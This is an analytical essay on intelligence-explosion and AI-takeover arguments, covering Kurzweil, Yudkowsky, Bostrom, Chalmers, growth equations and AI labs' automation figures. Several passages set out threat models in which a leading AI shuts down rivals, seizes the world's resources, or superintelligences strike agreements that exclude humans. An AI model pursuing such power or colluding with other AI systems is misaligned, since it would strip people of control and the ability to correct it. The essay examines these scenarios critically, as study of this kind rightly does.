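Kurzweil also expects power to stay dispersed. In "Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence", published in TIME in December 2014, he argued that AI was already very widely held rather than controlled by one or two groups. He expects this to last because, he says, the price of information technology halves every year. New devices start out expensive and bad and end up good and almost free. In 2005 he thought this took about a decade, and he expected it to take only two or three years by 2025.

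If capability doubles every year, a ten-year lag leaves the last users about a thousand times behind the first, while a lag of two or three years leaves them only four to eight times behind. So Kurzweil has a real argument that the gap between rich and poor users will shrink. But his argument is about who can afford to use AI, not who controls it. A billion people can have the same assistant on their phones while one company decides what it will do for them and keeps a stronger version for itself.

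When asked what would protect people from a pathological AI, Kurzweil said it would have to be "a yet more intelligent AI", and that history shows the more intelligent civilisation prevailing. If that is how conflicts end, anyone with a large enough lead can prevail over everyone else, however many people have weaker systems. In a later TIME essay, he conceded that an AI general enough to stop an attack could also be used to carry one out.

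Kurzweil's timetable is a further difficulty. He expects machines to match people by 2029, but he doesn't expect the artificial part of human intelligence to predominate until some time in the 2030s. In the years between, the most capable machines would still be separate from nearly everybody. This gap would be longer if the machines arrived on time but the brain implants were late, which is fairly likely given his record on biology. A machine or its owners could take control during the gap, before there was a merged humanity to share it.

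## Why do Yudkowsky and Bostrom expect one system to come out on top?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom expect the leading system to be able to stop others from catching up, whereas Kurzweil expected people and machines to become more capable together. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both argue that a machine able to improve itself might gain capability so quickly that a small lead becomes permanent. Yudkowsky defended this view in late 2008, in an online debate that he and Hanson later collected as a book, and wrote a more careful version five years later.

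### Returns on thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much intelligence an AI gains when it uses its intelligence to become more intelligent, for example by rewriting its own software, renting more computers or designing a successor. He called this gain a return on cognitive reinvestment and compared it to k, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to in a nuclear reactor. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1.

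The growth rate depends on the delay between rounds as well as on k. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. With the same k and no late neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky used the reactor as an illustration, not as evidence about AI.

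Yudkowsky described three cases and defended the third. If k is below 1, each improvement makes the next one harder to find, and a million artificial copies of John von Neumann achieve little more than one. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the whole economy and no single machine matters much, which is roughly the view he attributed to Hanson. If k is far above 1 and the delays are short, one AI improves enormously before anyone can react.

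### What he infers from hominid brains

Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection improved hominid brains by trial and error, without foresight. If each improvement had been ten times as hard to find as the one before, progress would have slowed dramatically. He sees no sign of this in the fossils. *Australopithecus* took about 3.2 million years to become *Homo erectus*, which took about 1.8 million more to become *Homo sapiens*. He admits that these intervals don't measure how much cognition improved during them.

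Yudkowsky also argues from brain size. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work with 19%, and extra thinking were worth little, natural selection would keep the energy saving and the brain would shrink, just as someone whose room is already bright enough spends less on lighting when bulbs become more efficient. But hominid brains grew, and human brains are now about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. Yudkowsky concludes that better "algorithms" in the brain made additional brain tissue more valuable, so one kind of improvement increased the benefit of another.

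This is good evidence against the view that intelligence always needs exponentially more hardware, since a fourfold increase was enough. It is much weaker evidence of how large the returns are, as Yudkowsky concedes. Selection for intelligence may have become much stronger once hominids were competing mainly with one another. In that case steady progress could hide diminishing returns, because ever-stronger selection was producing the same gain. Yudkowsky replies that if returns had diminished strongly, other species should have nearly caught up with humans. Millions of species are poisonous, for example, and none has poisons so good that it dominates the rest.

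A critic could answer that humans got ahead by crossing a threshold that nobody can cross twice. Language let people accumulate knowledge over generations, and much of what separates them from chimpanzees may come from that rather than from better individual brains. In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) similarly distinguish intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a wider ability to solve problems that includes the use of tools. Yudkowsky accepts that there may be such thresholds but doubts that humans have crossed all of them. People still can't copy a skill from one brain to another or rewrite their own mental code, so he thinks they may be only 1% of the way past the threshold of sharing knowledge. This guess is reasonable, but he has no measurement to support it.

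### From steady progress to an explosion

The next step is to imagine that the mind supplies the pressure to improve, instead of natural selection. Suppose intelligence I is proportional to X, the total effort that has gone into improving it, so that I = cX. Under steady natural selection, X grows at a constant rate, and so does I. Now suppose that the mind does the work itself, so X grows at a rate equal to I. Then:

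dI/dt = cI, so I = I₀e^(ct)

If returns are proportional, an AI that uses its intelligence to improve itself turns steady growth into exponential growth. If returns are slightly better than proportional, growth is faster than exponential and in theory reaches infinity on a finite date. If intelligence grows only with the logarithm of the work put into improving it, progress becomes very slow even though the AI is improving itself. Yudkowsky thinks the returns in hominid evolution look proportional or somewhat better, so he expects a self-improving AI either to get stuck early or to break through into very rapid growth, with few systems in between.

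But exponential growth can be slow. Depending on the constant c, intelligence could double in a day or a century, and we can't infer c for a computer program from fossils. So Yudkowsky needs separate reasons to think a program would improve quickly.

### Why a program might outpace human research

Human researchers already use science to make better instruments and computers, which help them do more science. Yet world economic growth has stayed roughly exponential rather than exploding. Yudkowsky attributes this to people reinvesting their gains in everything except the brain. The inventors of agriculture, science and computers could not use them to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or improve how those neurons process information. An AI could do the equivalent of all three.

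Yudkowsky also thinks that human groups waste most of their thinking. In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a "World Team" of over fifty thousand people, with about five thousand voting on a typical move. The team played far better than its best member could have alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky argues that a team of AIs could have copied its best player's skill into every member, whereas people have to explain their ideas in words and teach each new researcher almost from the beginning. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussion during the game, which weakens the example substantially.

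The length of each round of improvement also matters. An investment that returns 1.001 times its value in an hour, if it can be repeated every hour, returns more than 6,000 times its value in a year. That is far better than one that returns 100 times its value in a year. An AI would therefore prefer to rewrite its code or rent existing computers rather than wait for a new chip factory. Yudkowsky calls this fast growth "prompt", after the neutrons released without delay in nuclear fission.

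Yudkowsky accepts that an AI might have to wait for experiments and factories, which would slow it down much as the delayed neutrons slowed Fermi's reactor, but he thinks the wait might not seem long to humans. High-energy physicists have to wait for particle accelerators, and thinking faster would not get them built any sooner. But many laboratories close overnight so that their researchers can sleep, which suggests that the researchers hold up the work more than the equipment does.

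In Yudkowsky's example of how an AI could gain physical power, it works out how proteins fold, orders custom proteins from laboratories and uses them to build molecular machines. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the structures of most single proteins in a major test very accurately, but this did not lead to molecular factories. AlphaFold is a specialised tool, so this doesn't refute a claim about a general superintelligence, but it suggests that going from predicting protein structures to building the machines is a bigger step than his example implied. His scenario also assumes, as he states, that an AI can find large improvements in software before it runs out of ideas or needs new hardware.

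### Why the gains would stay in one project

Even if self-improvement does explode, many projects could explode together, each learning from the others. Yudkowsky asks why the leading country hasn't already left every other country behind if knowledge helps to produce more knowledge. He answers that knowledge crosses borders. When he wrote, China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at about 3%, because China could easily import knowledge that others had already produced. By contrast, hominids left chimpanzees behind because hominid genes did not spread to chimpanzees.

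Much depends on whether improvements to one AI would spread to others, as knowledge does, or stay within its own line, as genes do. Yudkowsky expected them mostly to stay. In 2013, AI projects used such different designs that a system could often relearn something from data more easily than it could take it from another system. Leading projects might also keep their methods secret. But he acknowledged that open-source chess programs had improved faster by sharing their algorithms. This and Hanson's arguments, he said, had moved him towards taking a shared intelligence explosion seriously.

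He expected one winner mainly because of the size of the returns. If someone found a trick that produced superintelligence in five seconds, a rival would be very unlikely to find the same trick in that time. He considered this example too extreme to be plausible, but it shows why the speed of takeoff matters relative to the gap between competitors. A seven-day lead is negligible if takeoff lasts ten years, but if the last and largest gains come within two days, the leading project can finish before its closest rival has begun them. It can then shut that rival down or restrict its growth.

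This reasoning is convincing if takeoff is that fast and the rival can't steal or copy the system in the meantime. The case for such a fast takeoff rests on the hominid evidence and on his assumption that software can improve a long way without new equipment. Yudkowsky accepted that the result might depend on policy, and that in some circumstances a well-funded project could build a large enough lead to become a singleton even if one wouldn't otherwise form.

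If one system gets that far ahead, people can no longer correct or punish it. Yudkowsky therefore concludes that the preferences of the first strongly self-improving AI could mostly determine the future of intelligent life from Earth. He didn't think this was necessarily bad. In 2013 he thought it would be very difficult, but possible, to give such an AI good preferences that it would keep as it improved.

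### Bostrom's route from takeoff to singleton

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) reaches a similar result with a more general model:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into improving a system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Intelligence grows quickly if optimisation power is high, recalcitrance is low, or both. *Superintelligence* describes an intelligence explosion in which the system contributes more and more of the effort to improve itself, until it contributes most of it.

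Suppose people outside supply 100 units of effort a year, a system with intelligence I supplies another I units, and recalcitrance is 2. When the system reaches 100, it contributes as much as everybody else, and its intelligence rises by (100 + 100) ÷ 2 = 100 points a year. When it reaches 900, it gains (100 + 900) ÷ 2 = 500 points a year. But if recalcitrance has risen to 10 by then, the system gains only 100 points a year, the same rate as at 100, despite the extra effort. Even with recalcitrance fixed at 2, the system would take about three years to go from 100 to 900.

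The equation alone cannot predict the outcome, which depends on how effort and difficulty change. Bostrom argues that the difficulty, which he calls recalcitrance, could be low near the human level, partly because a new system might suddenly be able to use a great deal of existing hardware or read everything on the internet. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on his book, one commenter objected that developers would probably have used those resources already, since a system is unlikely to reach human level without first reading the internet. The commenter also asked for numbers, because effort on many projects increases all the time without any of them outgrowing the rest of the world.

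Falling costs don't show that recalcitrance is low either. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* points out that in many industries with exponentially falling costs, production doubles faster than costs halve. Such an industry can improve steadily because people keep putting in more effort, even if improvement isn't getting any easier. Bostrom is therefore assuming low recalcitrance, though he gives reasons to think it possible.

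The speed of a takeoff affects whether the leader will face rivals. Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days, according to the summary in *Superintelligence 6*. If the closest competitors are a few months apart, the first one's fast takeoff will probably be over before the second one's begins. According to *Superintelligence*, a lead of months in reaching strong superintelligence might be enough to deal with any potential rivals. In a slow takeoff with the same lead, competitors would have years to copy the leader, buy its products or form an alliance against it.

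Katja Grace (2014) pointed out in *Superintelligence 7* that until a system does most of its own improvement, most of its progress comes from the rest of the world, so the rest of the world is probably improving at a similar rate. To come out on top, the leading system has to pull ahead quickly after that point.

In the same discussion, one participant argued that a project would not need to outproduce the rest of the world. It might only need to gain a well-chosen part of the economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or steal what others made. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that if a team with a billion-dollar budget became a thousand times as productive, it would still have fewer resources than the world's militaries. With a ten-thousandfold increase, it would produce only a modest fraction of world output. Christiano thought AI looked better suited to production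 than to war, but he agreed that a very fast change could produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. Without such a change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

### Why a machine might use its advantage

An actor with enough power to take over the world might not use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not try to form a world government by force. Bostrom therefore had to explain why a machine might behave differently.

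Part of his answer concerns risk. Suppose a government rates ruling the world at 100, destruction at 0 and its present position at 80. A gamble with an even chance of world rule or destruction is worth 50, so the government declines it. A machine that values resources in direct proportion to their quantity, and controls only a billionth of what it could have, would also rate the gamble at 50 but its present position at almost nothing. It might do better to wait for safer odds, but if a rival could overtake it, it would have a reason to act immediately.

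Human leaders also have moral objections to conquest. If a group seizes power together, its members must then decide who holds it, and each may fear a coup. A machine with a single set of goals would not have that problem. Walker suggests in *Superintelligent takeover* that even the moral objection might weaken if a state could disarm every other country safely, without killing anybody or damaging anything.

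The American case is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the United States may not have had a decisive advantage. A participant in Grace's discussion pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities might not have defeated it. American leaders may have held back partly because they expected to fail, so their restraint is little guide to what they would have done if they had been certain of an easy victory.

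Bostrom's explanation is persuasive if the machine wants as many resources as possible and has no objection to taking them. A machine with modest goals, or a strong commitment to obeying the law, might leave its rivals alone. So the explanation depends on the winner having certain motives, which greater intelligence alone doesn't guarantee.

If the machine uses its advantage, the singleton could last. Bostrom argued in 2005 that an agency with a decisive technological lead could prevent others from catching up in the technologies its security depended on. Better surveillance might help it stop challengers from arising inside its territory, perhaps permanently.

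### A singleton without AI

Bostrom's 2005 essay also gives a historical argument for a singleton, and this argument doesn't depend on a technological race. People once lived in hunter-gatherer bands, then formed chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and now also have regional alliances and international institutions. If social organisation keeps growing, it will eventually cover the whole world.

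Bostrom also gives a reason for people to want a singleton. Some problems, such as ending the kind of arms race that Vinge feared, are hard to solve while independent powers compete. A singleton could enforce an agreement to stop. Disasters may increase the demand for one, since governments created the League of Nations and the United Nations after the two world wars.

This argument doesn't depend on AI. Better lie detectors could help states trust a treaty, and an ordinary world federation could count as a singleton. Bostrom mentions AI as one of several technologies that might make a singleton easier to form, and he notes that cryptography could make some kinds harder to form. The argument also includes no date, so it can't support a forecast that one machine will take control soon after it becomes superintelligent.

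The trend is less regular than his summary suggests. The United Nations had 51 founding members and now has 193, largely because empires broke up. The last step may also differ from the earlier ones, because states often grew to fight or deter their neighbours, and a world government would have no neighbours. And a need for coordination doesn't guarantee that people will achieve it. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union refused. The distrust that keeps states from ending an arms race may also keep them from creating a common ruler.

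### The 2025 version

Some people now expect a country or company, rather than a machine, to gain a decisive lead. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call this view the "dominance doctrine" in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. Its supporters expect automated research to turn a small lead into an insurmountable one, and they assume the winner will be able to control its AI. Supporters of the "extinction doctrine" largely agree about how fast AI will progress but don't believe anyone will keep control of it.

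In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone will die. Developers train a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves as they want, rather than writing its goals into it line by line. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this training to produce strange preferences that the developers did not choose. They argue that a superintelligence with such preferences would use the world's resources for its own purposes and could defeat human resistance.

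The book keeps Yudkowsky's earlier view that a sufficiently powerful machine's preferences determine what happens, but it is much more pessimistic about people's ability to choose those preferences. In 2013 he could imagine a careful project winning the race and creating a friendly singleton. By 2025 he and Soares wanted an international halt to the race because they believed no project was close to knowing how to win it safely. They also put less weight on the idea of an AI rapidly rewriting its own code.

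Clara Collier, reviewing the book in the magazine *Asterisk*, thought this last change left a gap in the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity gets only one chance to make a superintelligence safe. That is easy to understand if an AI becomes vastly more capable almost overnight, but if progress is gradual, researchers might learn from the failures of weaker systems. The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar criticism and also objected that an AI with somewhat imperfect goals would not necessarily be catastrophic.

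Yudkowsky and Soares answer that even gradual progress has to reach a point where machines can overpower humanity. Until then, people can survive their mistakes, but no earlier test will have put a system in quite the same position. Max Harms, a researcher at their institute, defended the book against Collier on similar grounds. This is a good answer to the claim that the argument needs an overnight explosion. But it doesn't show that lessons from just before that point would be useless just after it, and slower progress would give researchers more of those lessons.

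The book's main claim can also be true without a single winner. Several superintelligences could remove humanity from power and then share the world or fight over it. Yudkowsky suggested in 2013 that machines might be able to trust one another by inspecting each other's source code. People can't prove their intentions that way, so the machines could reach agreements that exclude humans.

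## Does AI that improves AI lead to an intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion depends on whether each round of improvement helps the next enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Good assumed that it does, and Yudkowsky inferred it from human evolution. Economists have since turned the condition into a quantity that people can try to estimate, and so far the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold for an explosion.

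### Chalmers's argument and Thorstad's objections

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers restated Good's argument more carefully in an article called "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis". He used "AI" for a machine of human-level intelligence and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. He argued:

1. There will be AI before long, meaning within centuries.
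2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, meaning within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++.

Each premise assumes that no disaster, decision to stop or other obstacle gets in the way. The explosion happens in step 3, which Chalmers supports with a "proportionality thesis" that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine 10% more intelligent than its designers can design another that is 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on, the 25th machine is more than ten times as intelligent as the people who started. Chalmers thought the real gains might be larger. He suggested that Alan Turing was probably not vastly better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance.

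The Turing example is weak evidence for a claim about every round of AI improvement. Turing worked when the field was new, and the same talent might achieve much less after others had found the easy ideas.

David Thorstad's main objection in "Against the singularity hypothesis" is that research progress gets harder to sustain. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that keeping Moore's law going came to require more than eighteen times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Thorstad adds that any part of research that doesn't speed up becomes a bottleneck, that hardware will reach physical limits, and that exponential increases in computing power have often brought only linear gains at tasks such as chess. He thinks that a claim as extraordinary as the singularity hypothesis needs strong evidence, and that its defenders haven't supplied it.

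Thorstad is right that the proportionality thesis isn't obvious, but progress can speed up even as ideas get harder to find, if the amount of research grows faster than the difficulty. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) argues that progress in calendar time can accelerate when more contributors work in parallel and share their results, even if each improvement takes more work than the last. Companies took decades to multiply their chip researchers eighteenfold. If the researchers are programs, halving the computation each one needs doubles the number that can run on the same computers.

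In the chess example, whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, but Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. The same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Neither scale measures how much a better program would contribute to research, which is what matters for an intelligence explosion.

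### The growth equations

Let A be the capability of an AI system, and suppose that the rate at which it grows depends on how large it already is. The usual equation is

dA/dt = kA^p

where k is a constant. (Ord writes the power as r, but r has another meaning in much of this literature.) The growth rate, meaning growth as a proportion of A, is then kA^(p−1), and there are three cases:

- If p is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. With p = 1/2, for example, A eventually grows like the square of time.
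- If p is exactly 1, growth is exponential, as in Yudkowsky's case of proportional returns.
- If p is above 1, the growth rate rises with A, and the curve has a vertical asymptote, a date on which A would become infinite.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. The equation might still describe much of the rise, but something it leaves out must start to govern growth before the date of the asymptote.

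This equation makes it look as if all growth faster than exponential leads to an asymptote. Ord shows that this is only because the equation uses a power of A. For a general rule dA/dt = f(A), the time needed to rise from A₀ to infinity is

∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

This integral is finite if f(A) is A^1.001, but infinite if f(A) is A log A. In the logarithmic case the solution is A₀^(e^t), a double exponential like Kurzweil's. If A starts at 2, it reaches about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. This growth eventually overtakes every exponential, but A is still finite on every date. Kurzweil preferred A log A to higher powers of A because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge.

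This intermediate class is very narrow among smooth equations, but it becomes much wider once the model includes the time each round of improvement takes.

### Generation time

An AI system can't help build its successor until somebody has trained it and put it to work. Ord calls the time for one cycle of this loop the generation time. If it is always three months, a year contains four generations. Each adds a finite amount to A, so A is still finite at the end of the year, however large the gains are. The same is true if the generations get shorter but never fall below some minimum, even one second.

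An asymptote therefore requires infinitely many generations to fit into a finite time. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described in 1985 how this could happen. Suppose that programs do the research needed to double the speed of computers, and that the first doubling takes two years. The programs then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year and the third takes six months. These times add up to four years, even with infinitely many doublings.

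Ord proves that an asymptote requires the generation times to have a finite sum and the gains in A to have an infinite one. If successive generations take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the times shrink too slowly to have a finite sum, so there is no asymptote even if each generation is astronomically better than the last. If the sum is finite, adding the same fixed amount to A in each generation is enough.

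It is hard to see how anyone could bring the generation time close to zero. Training runs can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. Developing a new method of making chips can take decades. A program can rewrite the software around a fixed model within seconds, but Ord expects the gains from that alone to run out quickly.

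He thinks an explosion would likely have several phases. Growth would speed up as machines replace people and the generation time falls. Once the generation time can't fall any further, growth would settle into a very fast exponential. Finally, it would level off near a ceiling, which might be well below any physical limit, for example because neural networks can't do any better or because the training data lack some kinds of information.

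The lack of an asymptote is not very reassuring, because even if automation only made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would take a year. People would also find it difficult to tell which kind of growth they were in. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% looks like the approach to an asymptote, but if that pattern continued, A would grow as e^(0.05t²), which doesn't have one.

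### A model of automated research

Since nobody agrees on how to measure intelligence, many recent models measure efficiency instead, meaning how much AI labour a given stock of computers can supply. They use an equation from the economist Charles Jones's theory of growth:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is efficiency, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a productivity constant. The exponent λ represents crowding, meaning that researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make only about 1.5 times as much progress. The exponent β represents ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.4 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by about 24%.

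Now suppose that AI does all the research, and does it as well as people. The amount of labour is the amount of computing power, C, multiplied by efficiency, so L = CA. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, this is the basic growth equation with p = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if the extra labour from each improvement outweighs the extra difficulty of the next.

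Chan and colleagues use the same equation but describe it with the returns to research effort, defined in their supplement as r = λ/β. Both p and r are above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, so the two measures always give the same answer about whether progress accelerates, but they can differ on how quickly, as a worked case shows.

Take λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, so that p = 1.2 and r = 1.5. Suppose that efficiency is tripling every year when AI takes over, which is an initial growth rate of g = ln 3, or about 1.10 a year. The asymptote comes at

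t* = 1/((p − 1)g) = 1/(0.2 × 1.10) ≈ 4.6 years

and the growth rate at any earlier time t is g/(1 − t/t*). It has doubled after about 2.3 years and is ten times its starting value after 0.9t*, or about 4.1 years, when efficiency has risen 100,000-fold.

By then, efficiency is doubling about every 23 days. If it still took three months to train a new model, each model would have to be about sixteen times as efficient as the one before to stay on the curve. So training time could become a problem well before the asymptote.

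Chan and colleagues find that the pace would rise tenfold in about 1.5 years. They use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 and assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the one before, so nine take about 17 months.

The 1.5-year and 4.1-year results differ for two reasons. Efficiency starts out doubling every 4.5 months in their calculation and every 7.6 months in the worked case. Each doubling also raises the growth rate by 31% in their calculation, compared with 15% in the worked case. (They add up whole doublings instead of solving the equation, but this makes their answer about two months longer.) Their explosion is faster even though their r is lower, about 1.39 compared with 1.5. Their p is also about 1.39, but only because β happens to be close to 1.

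### Estimates of the returns

Chan and colleagues took λ and β from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's 2025 estimates for three subfields of AI research. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by the number of people who had published papers in each subfield, and estimated how much progress came with its growth. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold. But the 90% intervals are about 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the last excludes a process that fizzles out.

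Counting authors is a rough way to measure labour. If the count leaves out a neighbouring field that contributed ideas and grew at a different rate, the estimate of r will be too high or too low.

A bigger problem is that computing power grew rapidly throughout the period, and some ideas help much only when there is a lot of it. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small ones in small runs. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may therefore have depended on growing computing power, in which case r would be lower if the stock of computers were fixed. However, the estimates mostly omit improvements made after a model's initial training, so the true value of r could be higher.

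The average λ of 1.40 may be a sign of this problem. Crowding can only push λ below 1, and Ord's version of the model doesn't allow values above 1. A λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the researchers multiplies progress by about 2.6. If r stayed at 1.39 but λ were 1, β would be about 0.72, and the tenfold increase in pace would take about 1.9 years instead of 1.5. The difference isn't large, but this calculation assumes that r is right.

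### What could hold the loop back

AI research needs computers for experiments as well as labour, but the efficiency model assumes that AI labour is enough. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. If the automated workforce grew a thousandfold while the number of computers stayed the same, each researcher would have a thousandth as much computing power for experiments.

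Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace computing power, using variation in their relative prices. Chan and colleagues read the limited data as ruling out an explosion from software alone if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms wouldn't solve this by themselves, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion. If small experiments can predict how a large model will behave, computing power is a much less serious bottleneck. Nobody knows yet which is true, and Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive.

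Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that, after 2028, the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Models can partly make up for this by practising on problems whose answers a computer can check, as they already do in mathematics and programming. Computers can often check results in AI research quickly, but checking results in biology often requires slower laboratory work. AI might therefore rapidly get better at improving algorithms without getting equally better at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

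Even if AI speeds up progress in algorithms, the speedup might be brief. Suppose that running a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Reducing that process's compute to zero would cut the total only by half.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies similar reasoning to research itself. In the simple model, a large enough number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli considers this implausible, so he divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. When AI labour is unlimited, people spend all their time on the remaining human tasks, and the most that research can speed up is

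(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for σ, automating half the tasks allows at most a sixfold increase, while automating 90% allows one of about 370-fold. So an explosion doesn't require full automation, but the share of human tasks has to keep shrinking fast enough.

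Some people doubt that AI improving AI will lead to an intelligence explosion. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) accepts that AI can already improve parts of its own machinery. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has improved algorithms used to train the language model it runs on. He thinks this is far from a self-sustaining process, and compares it to research on the origin of life, where chemists can make many components of a cell but can't make them work together as a living cell. He also asks what an optimisation process would have had to optimise to discover calculus or general relativity.

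The comparison with cells is not very persuasive, because engineers already know how to build working AI systems, and the loop can accelerate while people still do part of the work. His question about new theories is harder to answer. If large advances depend on new conceptual frameworks and AI can't produce them, people must still do that share of the research, and by Tadepalli's formula it limits overall progress.

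The time that experiments take also limits research. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents that search for improvements by testing one hypothesis after another. More intelligent agents chose the best available hypothesis more often, but every agent needed the same time for each test. However hard the problem was, an agent that deliberately chose the best hypothesis 90% of the time could be at most nine times as fast as one that did so 10% of the time. When each test took a hundred times as long, as in a physical laboratory, even an agent that always chose correctly needed about 95 times as long to finish.

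Luuk built these limits into the simulation. His agents can't design a shorter test or run a thousand tests at once, which a real superintelligence presumably would do if it could. He also accepts that the limits are weaker for purely digital work, which includes most AI research. But a three-month training run is also a slow test, and the next decision may depend on its result.

### What the laboratories report

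Figures from AI companies suggest rapid automation. Anthropic says that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also says that AI was completing 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

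If this continues, the automated workforce could become very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens (fragments of text) a day. In one benchmark, models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the token count is off by a factor of ten. This assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power to run than current systems.

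The companies' figures need caution because the companies measure themselves and may benefit from appearing to be ahead. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work AI was leading. OpenAI's hundredfold increase would bring the share to 10% if the share started at 0.1%, but only to 1% if it started at 0.01%, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much any laboratory spends on this.

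The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how much of the research it does. If AI writes four-fifths of the code but people still decide which experiments are worth running, those decisions may determine how fast the research moves. OpenAI's own tests include research debugging problems that GPT-6 fails but experienced researchers can solve, though it takes them hours or days.

Estimates of productivity gains also vary. Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, put the gain at 1.4 to 2 times. Because both surveys rely on people's judgments of their own work, they are reasonable evidence that AI now helps substantially but don't reliably measure how much.

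### Is the loop self-sustaining yet?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The loop sustains itself if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- the return to research, which they set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both seemed to be tripling each year
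- the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on the index
- the number of points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7), which they estimate at 6.5

Each extra point therefore has to increase research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If research became four times as productive over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point added about 9%. At 15% a point, research would have become about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is getting stronger but isn't yet self-sustaining, even using an estimate they consider very likely too high.

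However, an average over 16 points might not show a recent change. If the first eight points made research only 1.2 times as productive, the last eight must have raised productivity by about 16% each, just above the threshold, to reach a fourfold increase. These numbers are invented, but Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been rising.

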